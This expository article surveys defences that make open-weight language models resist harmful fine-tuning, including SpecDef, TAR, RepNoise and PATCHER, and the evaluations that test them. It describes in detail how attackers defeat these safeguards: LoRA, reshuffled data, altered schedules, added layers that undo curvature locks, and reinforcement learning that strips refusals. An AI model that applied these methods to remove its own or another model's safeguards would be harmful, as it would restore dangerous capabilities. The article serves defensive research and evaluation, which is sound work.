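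The defender has to add this curvature without changing what the model does. The method, SpecDef, works on the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It multiplies the largest ones by a factor α and inserts another layer that cancels the change. For example, with α at 1,000,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.001&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2000&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

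The two matrices on the right give the same output as the original, but their gradients are very different. The defender needs no training data or simulated attack. The calculation takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model. Test scores of a treated eight-billion-parameter model changed by no more than about one point, even when α was a billion.

The 2026 paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, provides the theory. Rosati and colleagues start from a classical result for smooth, locally convex losses. The best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within ε of the minimum loss after

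$$k\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

steps, where L bounds the curvature, θ₀ is the starting point and θ* is the minimum. Multiplying L by 10,000 makes this guarantee 100 times weaker. They then prove a lower limit on the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$s_{\max}(H)\ \ge\ a\,b\,c_1c_2\; s_{\max}(W)$$

Here s_max is the largest singular value and W is one of the model's weight matrices. The proof assumes that some block of the Hessian is a product of three factors with W in the middle, which Rosati and colleagues show for standard architectures. The numbers a and b are singular values of the other two factors, and the cosines c₁ and c₂ describe how well the three factors align. If they align badly, the cosines approach zero and the limit constrains little, so SpecDef changes several singular values in several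 layers.

Together these results prove that SpecDef can raise the curvature as far as the defender likes. They don't prove that a given attack will be slow, because the classical result gives the number of steps that are enough in the worst case, and that attack may need fewer.

The experiments fill part of that gap. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned biosecurity, an α of 10,000 made training diverge within about 13 steps at all five step sizes, and accuracy stayed near 20%, below chance. An α of 10,000 also stopped LoRA attacks on gpt-oss, but 1,000 did not. Attacks using three optimisers that try to correct for curvature also failed at high α. In most of these runs the model broke down instead of learning slowly, which Rosati and colleagues count as a success for the defence.

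The lock blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful, so for now it deprives honest users of one of the main reasons to download an open-weight model. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions could target particular data. The lock is more plausible as protection against accidents, where nobody is trying to defeat it.

Against a deliberate attacker, the same paper proves that the lock has a price. Suppose the model has n layers and the largest singular value in any of them is M. An attacker can reduce that value to

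$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers. If M is a million and k is 3, the largest value falls to 100, and the model has about three times as many layers. Raising M from a million to a trillion only doubles the k that the attacker needs. The defender's multiplier therefore has to grow exponentially to impose a cost that grows linearly.

In a test on a language model with 360 million parameters, undoing an α of 100,000 required a model about four times as large as the locked one, and undoing an α of ten million required one about ten times as large. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Those increases are manageable for such a small model, but a tenfold increase in size could deter someone attacking a very large one. Simpler forms of the lock are even easier to undo. *Locking Pretrained Weights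 via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) notes that rescaling neighbouring layers alone leaves an imbalance that an attacker can see and correct.

Rosati and colleagues go further, arguing that every method that works by slowing convergence has this weakness. They prove that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, assuming the inputs are bounded and the network's other components don't amplify signals or curve too sharply. The remaining ways to slow training are to place the model in a bad local minimum or far from any harmful solution. They set these aside based on earlier research rather than their own proof, so the general claim is less secure than the theorem about singular values. The general claim also doesn't cover traps such as SEAM and CTRAP, which are meant to let the harmful loss fall while the model's other abilities collapse.

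## Why do defences fail when the attacker switches to LoRA or another method?

Training a model against simulated attacks protects it, at best, against the weight updates those attacks make. LoRA makes different updates because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. Changing the attack's data or step size also leads to different updates, and outside researchers have broken published defences with adjustments much smaller than a new training method.

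TAR, the best-documented case, was trained against simulated attacks that all used full-parameter fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity version with 26 attacks, usually of 500 steps, which differed in data, optimiser, step size, schedule and batch size. Two used LoRA. They report that TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, and against some step sizes outside the range used in training. They attribute both weaknesses to the choice of simulated attacks and expect that later work could easily fix them.

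TAR's developers chose many of the test attacks early in the project and added others after finding that those attacks broke intermediate versions of TAR. This makes the test harder than one drawn up entirely in advance, but it also means that the developers had already seen and responded to some of the attacks.

An average over many test attacks can hide a complete failure against one method. Suppose a defence keeps the model's accuracy at 25%, the score for guessing, under 24 attacks, but two LoRA attacks bring it back to 70%. The average is 28.5%, which looks like success. Qi and colleagues made this criticism of TAR's first version in their study of durable safeguards. That version was tested against 28 attacks. Twenty of them trained on the same biology text with different settings, and only two used LoRA, the method that worked best.

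### Small changes that broke two defences

That study, published at ICLR in 2025, is the most thorough outside test of TAR and RepNoise. Qi and colleagues chose these two defences because their developers had clearly stated what the attacker may do and what counts as failure. RepNoise's developers reported that their version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. For TAR's first version, its developers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

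The researchers attacked the weights the developers released and changed small details of the original tests. For TAR, they used the second release of the biosecurity model, except where noted in the table.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data, five runs each | At two of three step sizes, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model | Best run above 60% accuracy in all three attacks |
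| Training software | About as vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks more reliable and generally more successful |
| Step-size schedule | — | Most of the knowledge back in every run |
| Training data | 100 harmless examples restored most harmful answering | Text from the retain set restored most of the knowledge |
| Format of the exam questions | — | First release above 45% with no training at all; second release unaffected |
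| LoRA instead of full-parameter fine-tuning | — | Safeguard largely broken |

The first row is the most awkward for the developers because it involves no new attack. RepNoise's original test used the training data in a fixed order and generated replies without random sampling, so repeating it would have given the same result every time. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the results varied widely. The published figures fell within the new range, so the original report was accurate about its own run.

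When three attacks on TAR were repeated, the best run of each brought accuracy close to the undefended model's 70.5%. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had brought accuracy back to about 45%. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

TAR's original tests missed this because of the data-order bug described earlier. After fixing it, Tamirisa and colleagues averaged the results of every test attack over three seeds, and they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of 5,000.

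The durability study's attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, twice the usual length in TAR's current tests, so some of their success falls outside what the developers now claim. The weakness against LoRA is still within the scope of those claims, because it also appears in the developers' own tests.

The attack software mattered because a badly built attack makes any defence look strong. RepNoise's attack code calculated the loss on the prompt and on padding, the filler that brings examples to the same length, as well as on the harmful reply, so some of the attacker's training went into predicting filler. Qi and colleagues replaced this code with a widely used public program that calculated the loss only on the reply. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, but they kept those data in the main comparison so that their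 results could be compared with the original ones.

Qi and colleagues take the results with harmless data as a sign that the defences hid information without removing it. For RepNoise this is convincing, since a hundred examples with no harmful requests can't have taught the model how to answer harmful requests. The case against TAR is a little weaker, because the retain set is mostly biology text and may teach background that helps with the exam.

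One of TAR's original attacks used LoRA but otherwise had the same settings as the full-parameter attack that reached about 45%, and it largely broke the safeguard. TAR's developers reported this result in the first version of their paper without emphasising it, and Qi and colleagues reproduced it. Since only the training method differed, the explanation has to lie in how LoRA changes the weights.

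### How LoRA's first step differs

Let G be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to one weight matrix W. A plain full-parameter step changes W by −ηG. LoRA instead writes the matrix as W₀ + (α/r)BA and trains only A and B, whose gradients follow from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G$$

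B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero too, and the first step changes only B, from zero to −η(α/r)GAᵀ. Multiplying the new B by A and by the scaling constant gives the change in W:

$$\Delta W_{LoRA}=-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} G A^{\top}A,\qquad \Delta W_{full}=-\eta\,G$$

The extra factor AᵀA removes every part of the gradient that A can't detect. A small example has rank 1, α/r = 1, η = 0.1 and

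$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Then GAᵀ is the column (1, 3), and the two steps are

$$\Delta W_{full}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.2\\-0.3&-0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_{LoRA}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&0\\-0.3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

LoRA doesn't change the second column because A gives the second input zero weight. To first order, the full step lowers the attacker's loss by 3.0 and the LoRA step by 1.0. The two steps' directions differ by about 55 degrees.

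From the second step on, A changes as well. If G stayed the same, the total change after two steps would be

$$\Delta W_{full}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&-0.4\\-0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_{LoRA}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.22&-0.028\\-0.66&-0.084\end{pmatrix}$$

LoRA has begun to change the second column, but only slightly. With a rank of 1, the two columns of its update must also stay proportional, so it can never match the full-parameter change exactly.

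The difference is much larger in a real model. If a matrix is 4096 columns wide and a rank-16 LoRA's A starts with random numbers, as is usual, A limits the first step to 16 of 4096 possible input directions. If the gradient has no special relation to those directions, the step keeps about 0.4% of the gradient's squared length and makes an angle of about 86 degrees with the full-parameter step.

The angle over a whole attack may be quite different from the calculated one, because real gradients often concentrate in a few directions, training aligns LoRA's A matrix with the useful ones, and practical optimisers rescale each step. Still, the calculation gives no reason to expect the two paths to coincide, or to expect a defence trained on one to work on the other.

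LoRA can get past a defence built for full-parameter attacks, even though full-parameter fine-tuning can produce any weight change that LoRA can. A defence that held against every full-parameter change would also hold against LoRA, but TAR's training covers only some of those changes. It follows the particular paths that gradient steps take from the current weights and checks the model at points along them.

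The same two-by-two example shows how such a check can miss something. Suppose the recovered knowledge depends on the weights through the score

$$s=w_{22}-4\,w_{11}$$

where w₁₁ is the top-left weight and w₂₂ the bottom-right. The full-parameter step changes s by −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. A defender who simulates that step sees no recovery at all. The LoRA step changes s by 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. The score is invented, but nothing about it is exotic. Any quantity that is flat in one direction can be steep in another.

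### Which explanation fits?

The geometry shows that a defence could fail against LoRA, but not why TAR did. Researchers have several explanations, some with much more evidence than others.

The best supported explanation is a mismatch between simulated and real attacks. TAR's developers showed in one case that adding a missing type of attack to the simulations made the model resist it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* provides a second kind of evidence from PATCHER, the defence that reuses one long simulated attack for many updates. Its developers attacked the same protected model with harmful examples from three collections. The simulated attacks had used different examples from one of those collections. The figures are averages over three sets of test requests.

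| Attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the simulated attacks | 51.1% | 20.9% | 30.2 points |
| Second collection | 55.6% | 34.6% | 21.0 points |
| Third collection | 57.5% | 48.1% | 9.4 points |

The protection shrank by more than two thirds when only the source of the data changed. Mismatch may also explain why TAR fails against LoRA, but this is still conjecture. Neither TAR's developers nor its critics report the direct test, which would be to add LoRA attacks to TAR's simulations and measure the difference.

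Another possibility is that the defence makes training unstable along the simulated paths without making the knowledge hard to reach. In two of the attacks that TAR often resisted, Qi and colleagues found that the gradients became enormous in the first few steps and the loss shot up. They suspect that these attacks failed because the oversized updates damaged the model. When they used a schedule designed to keep the start of training stable, the spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly to near zero, and accuracy on the biosecurity questions recovered consistently.

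That experiment was designed to test a suspected cause, so the explanation has fairly good support for these full-parameter attacks, but it is only a conjecture for LoRA. A LoRA attack starts with a restricted change to the weights, which might avoid the same explosion, but the published plots of loss and gradients cover only full-parameter attacks.

Defences for image classifiers have failed in similar ways. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier uses the gradient to find which pixels to alter. Some defences made that gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that gradients can't pass through, which became known as gradient masking. The images that fooled the classifier still existed, and attackers found them by approximating the gradient or searching without it. Qi and colleagues compare the two fields more broadly, pointing out that after a decade of research on classifiers,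 published defences still regularly fail against slightly adapted attacks. The parallel with TAR is loose, because TAR's gradients explode, while masked gradients are often missing or misleading. But in both cases the defence blocks a particular search without removing what the attacker is searching for.

A third explanation is that refusal depends on relatively few directions in the weights, so a low-rank change is enough to undo it. Earlier pruning experiments support the premise for refusal in Llama-2 models. But TAR's main application is restricting knowledge, which probably involves far more of the model than refusal does. The argument also explains only why LoRA can succeed, not why it would do better than full-parameter fine-tuning, which can change the weights in the same few directions.

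Finally, LoRA might succeed because its small updates leave the rest of the model intact. An attacked TAR model usually loses much of its general ability, so it may fail the exam even if it still contains the facts. A change confined to a few directions might recover the facts without doing that damage. This idea fits well with the instability explanation and with the TAR model's fragility before any attack. In the durability study, the second release solved 4.8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because it often produced nonsense. However, nobody has yet linked LoRA's success to preserved general ability. Doing so would require measuring both knowledge and general ability at many points along matched LoRA and full-parameter attacks.

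These accounts can all be partly true. Mismatch describes when a defence is likely to fail, and the other three are guesses about how. The developer's best fix depends on the explanation. If the problem is missing examples, adding LoRA to the simulated attacks should help. If TAR mostly works by destabilising training, then any sufficiently stable attack is a threat, and the developer would have to change the training objective as well as the list of simulated attacks.

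### Full-parameter attacks on defences meant for LoRA

Defences can also fail when the attacker switches from LoRA to full-parameter fine-tuning. The PATCHER paper notes that most defences applied before release, including Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise and AntiDote, were designed mainly with parameter-efficient fine-tuning in mind, and argues that they fall short against full-parameter attacks. Its experiments tested Vaccine and Booster on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the best of several settings for each. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the same three sets of test requests. A higher LoRA rank lets the attacker change the weights in more directions.

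| Attack | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, smaller steps | 51.1% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| Full-parameter, larger steps | 79.9% | 68.3% | 82.4% | 64.4% |
| LoRA of rank 32, smaller steps | 1.3% | 16.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| LoRA of rank 32, larger steps | 67.5% | 78.7% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
| LoRA of rank 128, smaller steps | 8.9% | 51.0% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
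| LoRA of rank 128, larger steps | 73.9% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 63.3% |

Booster only just fits the argument. It did better than ordinary safety training against rank-32 LoRA, but no better, or slightly worse, against everything else. Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training in five of the six tests, so here it can hardly count as a LoRA defence that failed to transfer. With larger steps, every model in the table answered more than 60% of harmful requests, whichever method the attacker used.

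Step size mattered at least as much as the choice between LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning. With rank-32 LoRA, increasing the step size raised the attack's success rate against ordinary safety training from 1.3% to 67.5%. Switching to full-parameter fine-tuning with equally large steps added another 12 percentage points.

The third row also shows how a weak defence can seem effective. Against the gentlest LoRA attack, Booster and PATCHER look almost perfect, but so does a model with no special defence. A developer who tested only such attacks, without an undefended model for comparison, would conclude that nearly any method works.

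In the same rows, LoRA did less harm than full-parameter fine-tuning to the model with ordinary safety training whenever the step sizes were equal. LoRA therefore does not seem to be the stronger attack in general. Its success against TAR seems specific to TAR, or at least to defences trained in a similar way.

### Training against more kinds of attack

The obvious response to a successful attack is to simulate it during training. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with TAR for attacks that alternate between harmless and dangerous text, accuracy after such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This shows, as they say, that a developer can patch specific weaknesses.

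It is less clear how much the benefit extended to other attacks. The average over all 26 test attacks also fell, but that average includes the patched attacks, so it could have fallen even if no other attack became harder. Eight of the 26 still recovered much of the knowledge. The developers also knew exactly which weakness they were repairing, and an attacker has no reason to reuse an attack that a released model already resists.

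AntiDote, which Sanyal, Ray and Mandal proposed in 2025, tries to cover LoRA attacks more broadly. It trains a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights, to generate harmful LoRA additions for the model. Training alternates between improving the hypernetwork's attacks and teaching the model to stay safe despite them. This is attractive compared with TAR because the hypernetwork, once it works, can produce a new weight change directly, without dozens of gradient steps, and it keeps adapting as the defence improves.

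AntiDote trains the model only against generated LoRA additions, so the training doesn't cover full-parameter attacks. The generated additions also may not resemble those an attacker would produce by training on real data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* lists AntiDote among the defences designed mainly for parameter-efficient attacks but does not test it. It is not known whether AntiDote would withstand the full-parameter tests that Booster failed.

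PATCHER takes the opposite approach and simulates longer full-parameter attacks. In each round, an attack of 300 steps produces a weight change δ, and the next 1,000 updates minimise

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,L_{safe}(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12\,L_{safe}(\theta)$$

where L_safe is the cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful requests. Putting all the weight on the term with δ sometimes made the model incoherent.

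Reusing δ reduces the computation needed for long attacks. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 updates, or 0.3 steps per update, compared with 64 for TAR. On the developers' hardware, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 hours when the attacks and updates ran in parallel, while ordinary safety training took one hour. Protection weakened as each δ was reused for more updates. Attack success on one set of test requests was 8.8% with 200 updates per δ, 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000.

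PATCHER gave little protection when it simulated 50 attack steps and much more with 300, but beyond that the gains tapered off. The PATCHER paper suggests that simulated and real attacks on different data drift further apart as they get longer. If so, more computing power alone can't make up for simulating the wrong attack.

PATCHER also reduced harmful answers in larger models. After the standard attack, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with PATCHER answered 28.2% of harmful requests, compared with 54.4% after ordinary safety training. The eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 answered 46.0% with PATCHER and 76.8% with ordinary safety training. Both reductions are large, but few developers would call the Llama-3 model safe when it still answers nearly half of harmful requests.

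Even these gains depend heavily on which model grades the answers. The main results use one language model, Qwen3-Max, as the judge. When four other models graded the replies to the standard attack on the smallest model, PATCHER still did best, but its lead over ordinary safety training shrank from 30 points to between 3 and 6. Those judges rated only 14% to 22% of replies from the model with ordinary safety training as harmful, compared with 51% for Qwen3-Max. A student who labelled a sample of replies by hand agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" ratings across the three test sets, but one student's labels are weak evidence for preferring one judge to four others. PATCHER's ranking therefore looks reliable, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

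### Does a longer list generalise?

PATCHER helps answer this question because it simulates only one kind of attack but was tested against many others. Some of its protection carried over to the standard test attack, which lasted 2,000 steps, far longer than the simulated ones. PATCHER also still outperformed ordinary safety training when the attacker trained on harmless examples first and harmful ones afterwards, with an attack success rate of 30.8% compared with 44.5%.

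Most surprisingly, PATCHER also helped against jailbreak prompts, which had played no part in its training. Compared with ordinary safety training, it cut the success rates of three automated jailbreak methods from 53.5% to 15.0%, from 12.0% to 1.5% and from 95.5% to 53.5%. Nobody had adapted these methods to PATCHER, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Still, making a model less sensitive to changes in its weights also seems to make it somewhat less sensitive to jailbreak prompts.

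Other changes to the attack removed most or all of PATCHER's benefit. Against LoRA with smaller steps, PATCHER did about as well as ordinary safety training, and with larger steps it did 6.5 to 10.6 points better. Results also varied widely with the optimiser. Attacks on PATCHER succeeded 4.0% of the time with one alternative optimiser and 44.9% with another. This is partly because some optimisers train better than others at the chosen step size, since the same two had success rates of 7.1% and 55.7% against the model with ordinary safety training.

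Changing the attacker's loss was worse for PATCHER. In four tests, the attacker began with a loss other than the usual cross-entropy on harmful answers, then continued with ordinary fine-tuning. PATCHER did better than ordinary safety training in two of them and worse in the other two, with success rates between 28.1% and 44.6%. PATCHER's developers examined one of these losses, which lowers the probability of refusals as well as raising that of harmful answers. They found that the probability of refusals fell sharply after about 500 steps. PATCHER's training had kept safe answers likely when the attacker only raises the probability of harmful ones. The developers propose adding more losses, optimisers and step sizes to the simulations.

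Protection generalises mostly to attacks that change the weights in a similar way. This suggests that developers would do better to train against simulated attacks whose weight changes differ as much as possible than to add each new successful attack to the training set. They could also keep some types of attack out of training to test whether protection extends to them. If a defence trained on full-parameter and LoRA attacks also resisted a third method it wasn't trained on, that would be much stronger evidence of generalisation than success against a new random seed or a slightly different step size.

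Making a model insensitive to more kinds of training can also make it harder to teach new tasks. After full-parameter fine-tuning on data that were mostly maths problems, the PATCHER model solved 29.6% of the questions on a maths test. With LoRA and smaller steps, it solved 16.6% at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 128, while the Booster model solved 8.0% and 4.3% at the same ranks. PATCHER's developers suspect that a small low-rank update may no longer be enough to teach such a model a new task. Many people with modest hardware use LoRA to adapt open-weight models, so a defence that stopped LoRA attacks might also stop a lot of legitimate customisation.

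## How should a claim of resistance be tested?

Suppose a developer reports that a defended model still refuses harmful requests after 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The defence may have blocked the attack, or only delayed its success until step 600. A single measurement at step 500 can't distinguish the two, and the difference matters because an attacker with the weights can keep training.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. Let H be a model's harmfulness after an attack A, and 𝒯 the set of attacks the developer tried. These are only some of the attacks that the budget allows (𝒜_B, as before), so

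$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{T}}H\big(A(\theta)\big)\ \le\ \max_{A\in\mathcal{A}_B}H\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

A developer measures how well a safeguard withstands the attacks it tests, but a claim of resistance is about the attacks a real attacker would try. One successful attack refutes the claim, while failed attacks support it only to the extent that they resemble those a real attacker would try.

Older research on adversarial attacks offers a simple check, which Zloczower and colleagues apply to fine-tuning. The tester plots harmfulness against the number of attack steps, and if doubling the steps still raises harmfulness, the test stopped too early.

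The tester also needs to attack an undefended copy of the same model in the same way. In the PATCHER experiments, gentle LoRA attacks left even the model with no special defence looking almost perfectly safe. The comparison also shows how much delay the defence buys. If the defended model takes n_D steps to reach a given level of harmfulness and the undefended one takes n₀, the defence multiplies the attacker's work by

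$$\frac{n_D}{n_0}$$

With 100 steps against 20, the factor is five. That sounds substantial, but it costs the attacker only 80 extra steps.

Finally, the tester has to measure capability alongside harmfulness, since an attack can also ruin the model.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then attacked each defended model with LoRA at three step sizes, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way.

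Each run trained on 9,000 harmful examples three times, for 3,375 steps, and the researchers saved the model at 21 points along the way. At each point, an automatic judge called StrongREJECT read the model's replies to 1,000 harmful requests and scored them from 0 to 1 on how useful they were for the harmful purpose. The researchers measured capability as average accuracy across samples from four general multiple-choice tests, 600 questions in all.

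In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. This is a fairly weak result because it counts even tiny increases, the smallest of which was 0.022. The average increase of 0.372 is much more informative. On Llama-3.1 with the largest steps, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. Differences of up to 0.013 are small enough to depend on which requests were in the test, so the defences had made practically no difference by then.

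Most defended models started becoming more harmful during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as the undefended ones. Their capability varied much more. The table shows four of the runs with the largest steps.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
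| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model harmful and also improved its scores on the general tests. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training ruin the model, but here the model lost only seven points of accuracy while its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. With VAA on Qwen3, capability fell to about the level of guessing. Harmfulness had peaked at 0.363 earlier in that run, so an attacker who stopped sooner might have got a better model, which a tester who measured only the endpoint would have missed.

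VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, as its harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any step size. But the defence had already reduced the model's capability considerably at release, to 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. VAA also failed on Llama-3.1 along with the other five, which suggests that its resistance on Zephyr depended on something about that particular pairing.

Zloczower and colleagues deliberately kept the attack simple, using the same data and training objective against every defence, so a more inventive attacker could probably do better. They used one dataset and one random seed (the number that fixes chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data). The single seed matters more for the exception than for the failures, because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while one failed attack on Zephyr is weak evidence that another would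 fail.

The researchers tested six of the 15 defences in their survey, but not TAR or RepNoise. They had to adapt sharpness-aware unlearning to refusal, because its developers had built it to restrict knowledge. For four of the defences, they chose the settings partly with the same 600 questions that they later used to measure capability, so those capability scores may be slightly too high. The attacks were also limited to three passes through the data, and VAA on Zephyr might have failed in a longer attack.

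### Searching for a stronger attack

Training for longer is only one of the attacker's options. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to search over many others. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using weights that the defences' own developers had released:

- TAR
- circuit breakers
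- Triplet, which extends circuit breakers by training the model to separate harmful from harmless hidden states
- LAT, which disturbs the hidden states during training
- ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the model's internal refusal signal

Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one disturbed its internal representations while the model ran. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they used a program to try 40 combinations of settings. They discarded any combination that lowered accuracy by more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They then kept the remaining combination with the highest StrongREJECT score.

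Without the limit on lost accuracy, the search for fine-tuning settings can select models that look dangerous but are too inaccurate to do much harm. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings for harmfulness alone, full-parameter fine-tuning reduced the ReFAT model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to zero, although its replies still scored as harmful.

With the limit in place, at least one attack still succeeded against every model. The strongest attack brought the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.88. With Triplet, the strongest attack still reached 0.87, although the average over all malicious attacks fell from 0.77 to 0.52. Hossain and colleagues regard Triplet as the leading defence, partly because it left general ability almost unchanged. The lower average means an attacker may have to try more attacks before finding one that works well, but Triplet gave almost no protection against an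 attacker who tries them all.

TAR lowered the strongest attack's result much more, to about 0.67, but before any attack the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 16%, compared with 44% for the ordinary model. The 0.67 figure contradicts Hossain and colleagues' statement that every model with more than a billion parameters ended above 0.77.

A revised version of the paper shows how much such rankings depend on the test. It uses different training data for the attacks and reports scores from a second judge. On that judge's scores, malicious attacks average 0.76 against the ordinary model, 0.70 against Triplet and 0.41 against TAR. Triplet's advantage over the ordinary model has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.06.

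Searching for each method's best settings also changes how LoRA compares with full-parameter fine-tuning. In the PATCHER experiments, which used the same step size for both methods, LoRA did less harm to a model with ordinary safety training. In TamperBench, which used the best settings for each method, LoRA was at least as harmful as full-parameter fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, with a similar or smaller loss of general ability. A comparison at one fixed step size can therefore make either method look weak.

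A model can score low on harmfulness after an attack even if its safeguard failed. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 for harmfulness and the eight-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the small model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. By contrast, the TAR model refused 38% of the time after such attacks, compared with 10% for the ordinary Llama, so at least part of its advantage came from refusals that survived.

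TamperBench covers only refusal, and its five defended models all derive from one original model. Its capability test has only 140 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 44% will score between about 36% and 52% in 95% of tests. Comparing scores before and after an attack on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but the noise is still large compared with a limit of 10%. Some of the selected attacks may therefore have done more damage than the test showed, and some of the rejected attacks may have done less.

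### Combining safety and capability in one score

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine the two measures by multiplying them. Their test is about knowledge restriction, so safety at step t is the error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. They measure both every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and average the product over the attack:

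$$\mathrm{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\times\mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. (The published formula omits the division by T, but the published scores, all between 0 and 1, make sense only with it.) Multiplying at each step prevents a model from scoring high by being safe at one time and capable at another.

For the TAR model, safety averaged 0.917 over the attack and capability 0.144. The product of these averages is

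$$0.917\times0.144\approx0.132$$

The published score is slightly higher, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. It can differ from 0.132 because the average of a product exceeds the product of the averages if safety and capability tend to rise and fall together. By any of these figures, TAR came last of the 11 models tested, while the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316.

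The safety figure is suspicious, though, because an error rate of 0.917 means the model answered only about 8% of the questions correctly, far fewer than it would by guessing. It probably often failed to give a valid answer at all. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem before any attack, when the model left out the required letter in 22% of its MMLU-Pro replies.

The combined score can also be the same for a dangerous model and a useless one. A model that guesses on every four-option question has a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, which multiply to about 0.19. A fluent model that correctly answers 70% of the dangerous questions and 63% of the general ones has a safety of 0.3 and a capability of 0.63, which also multiply to about 0.19. The separate curves are more useful than the combined score because they let an evaluator tell the two models apart.

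Small differences in the score mean little. The LAT model scored 0.321, just ahead of the undefended model's 0.316, and Dahlgren and Muhamed describe it as the best balanced of the defended models. But changing only the number of examples per attack step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the defence, because the undefended model was Llama 3.1 and the defended ones were built on Llama 3.

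### A developer's test before release

A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

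They started from a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, giving it a web browser and expert data, and in cybersecurity, giving it a command-line terminal and 264 exercises. In each exercise, the model has to break into a practice system or solve a similar puzzle.

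One biology test shows why the extra training was necessary. It consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20%. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, but after the extra training the model scored above the experts.

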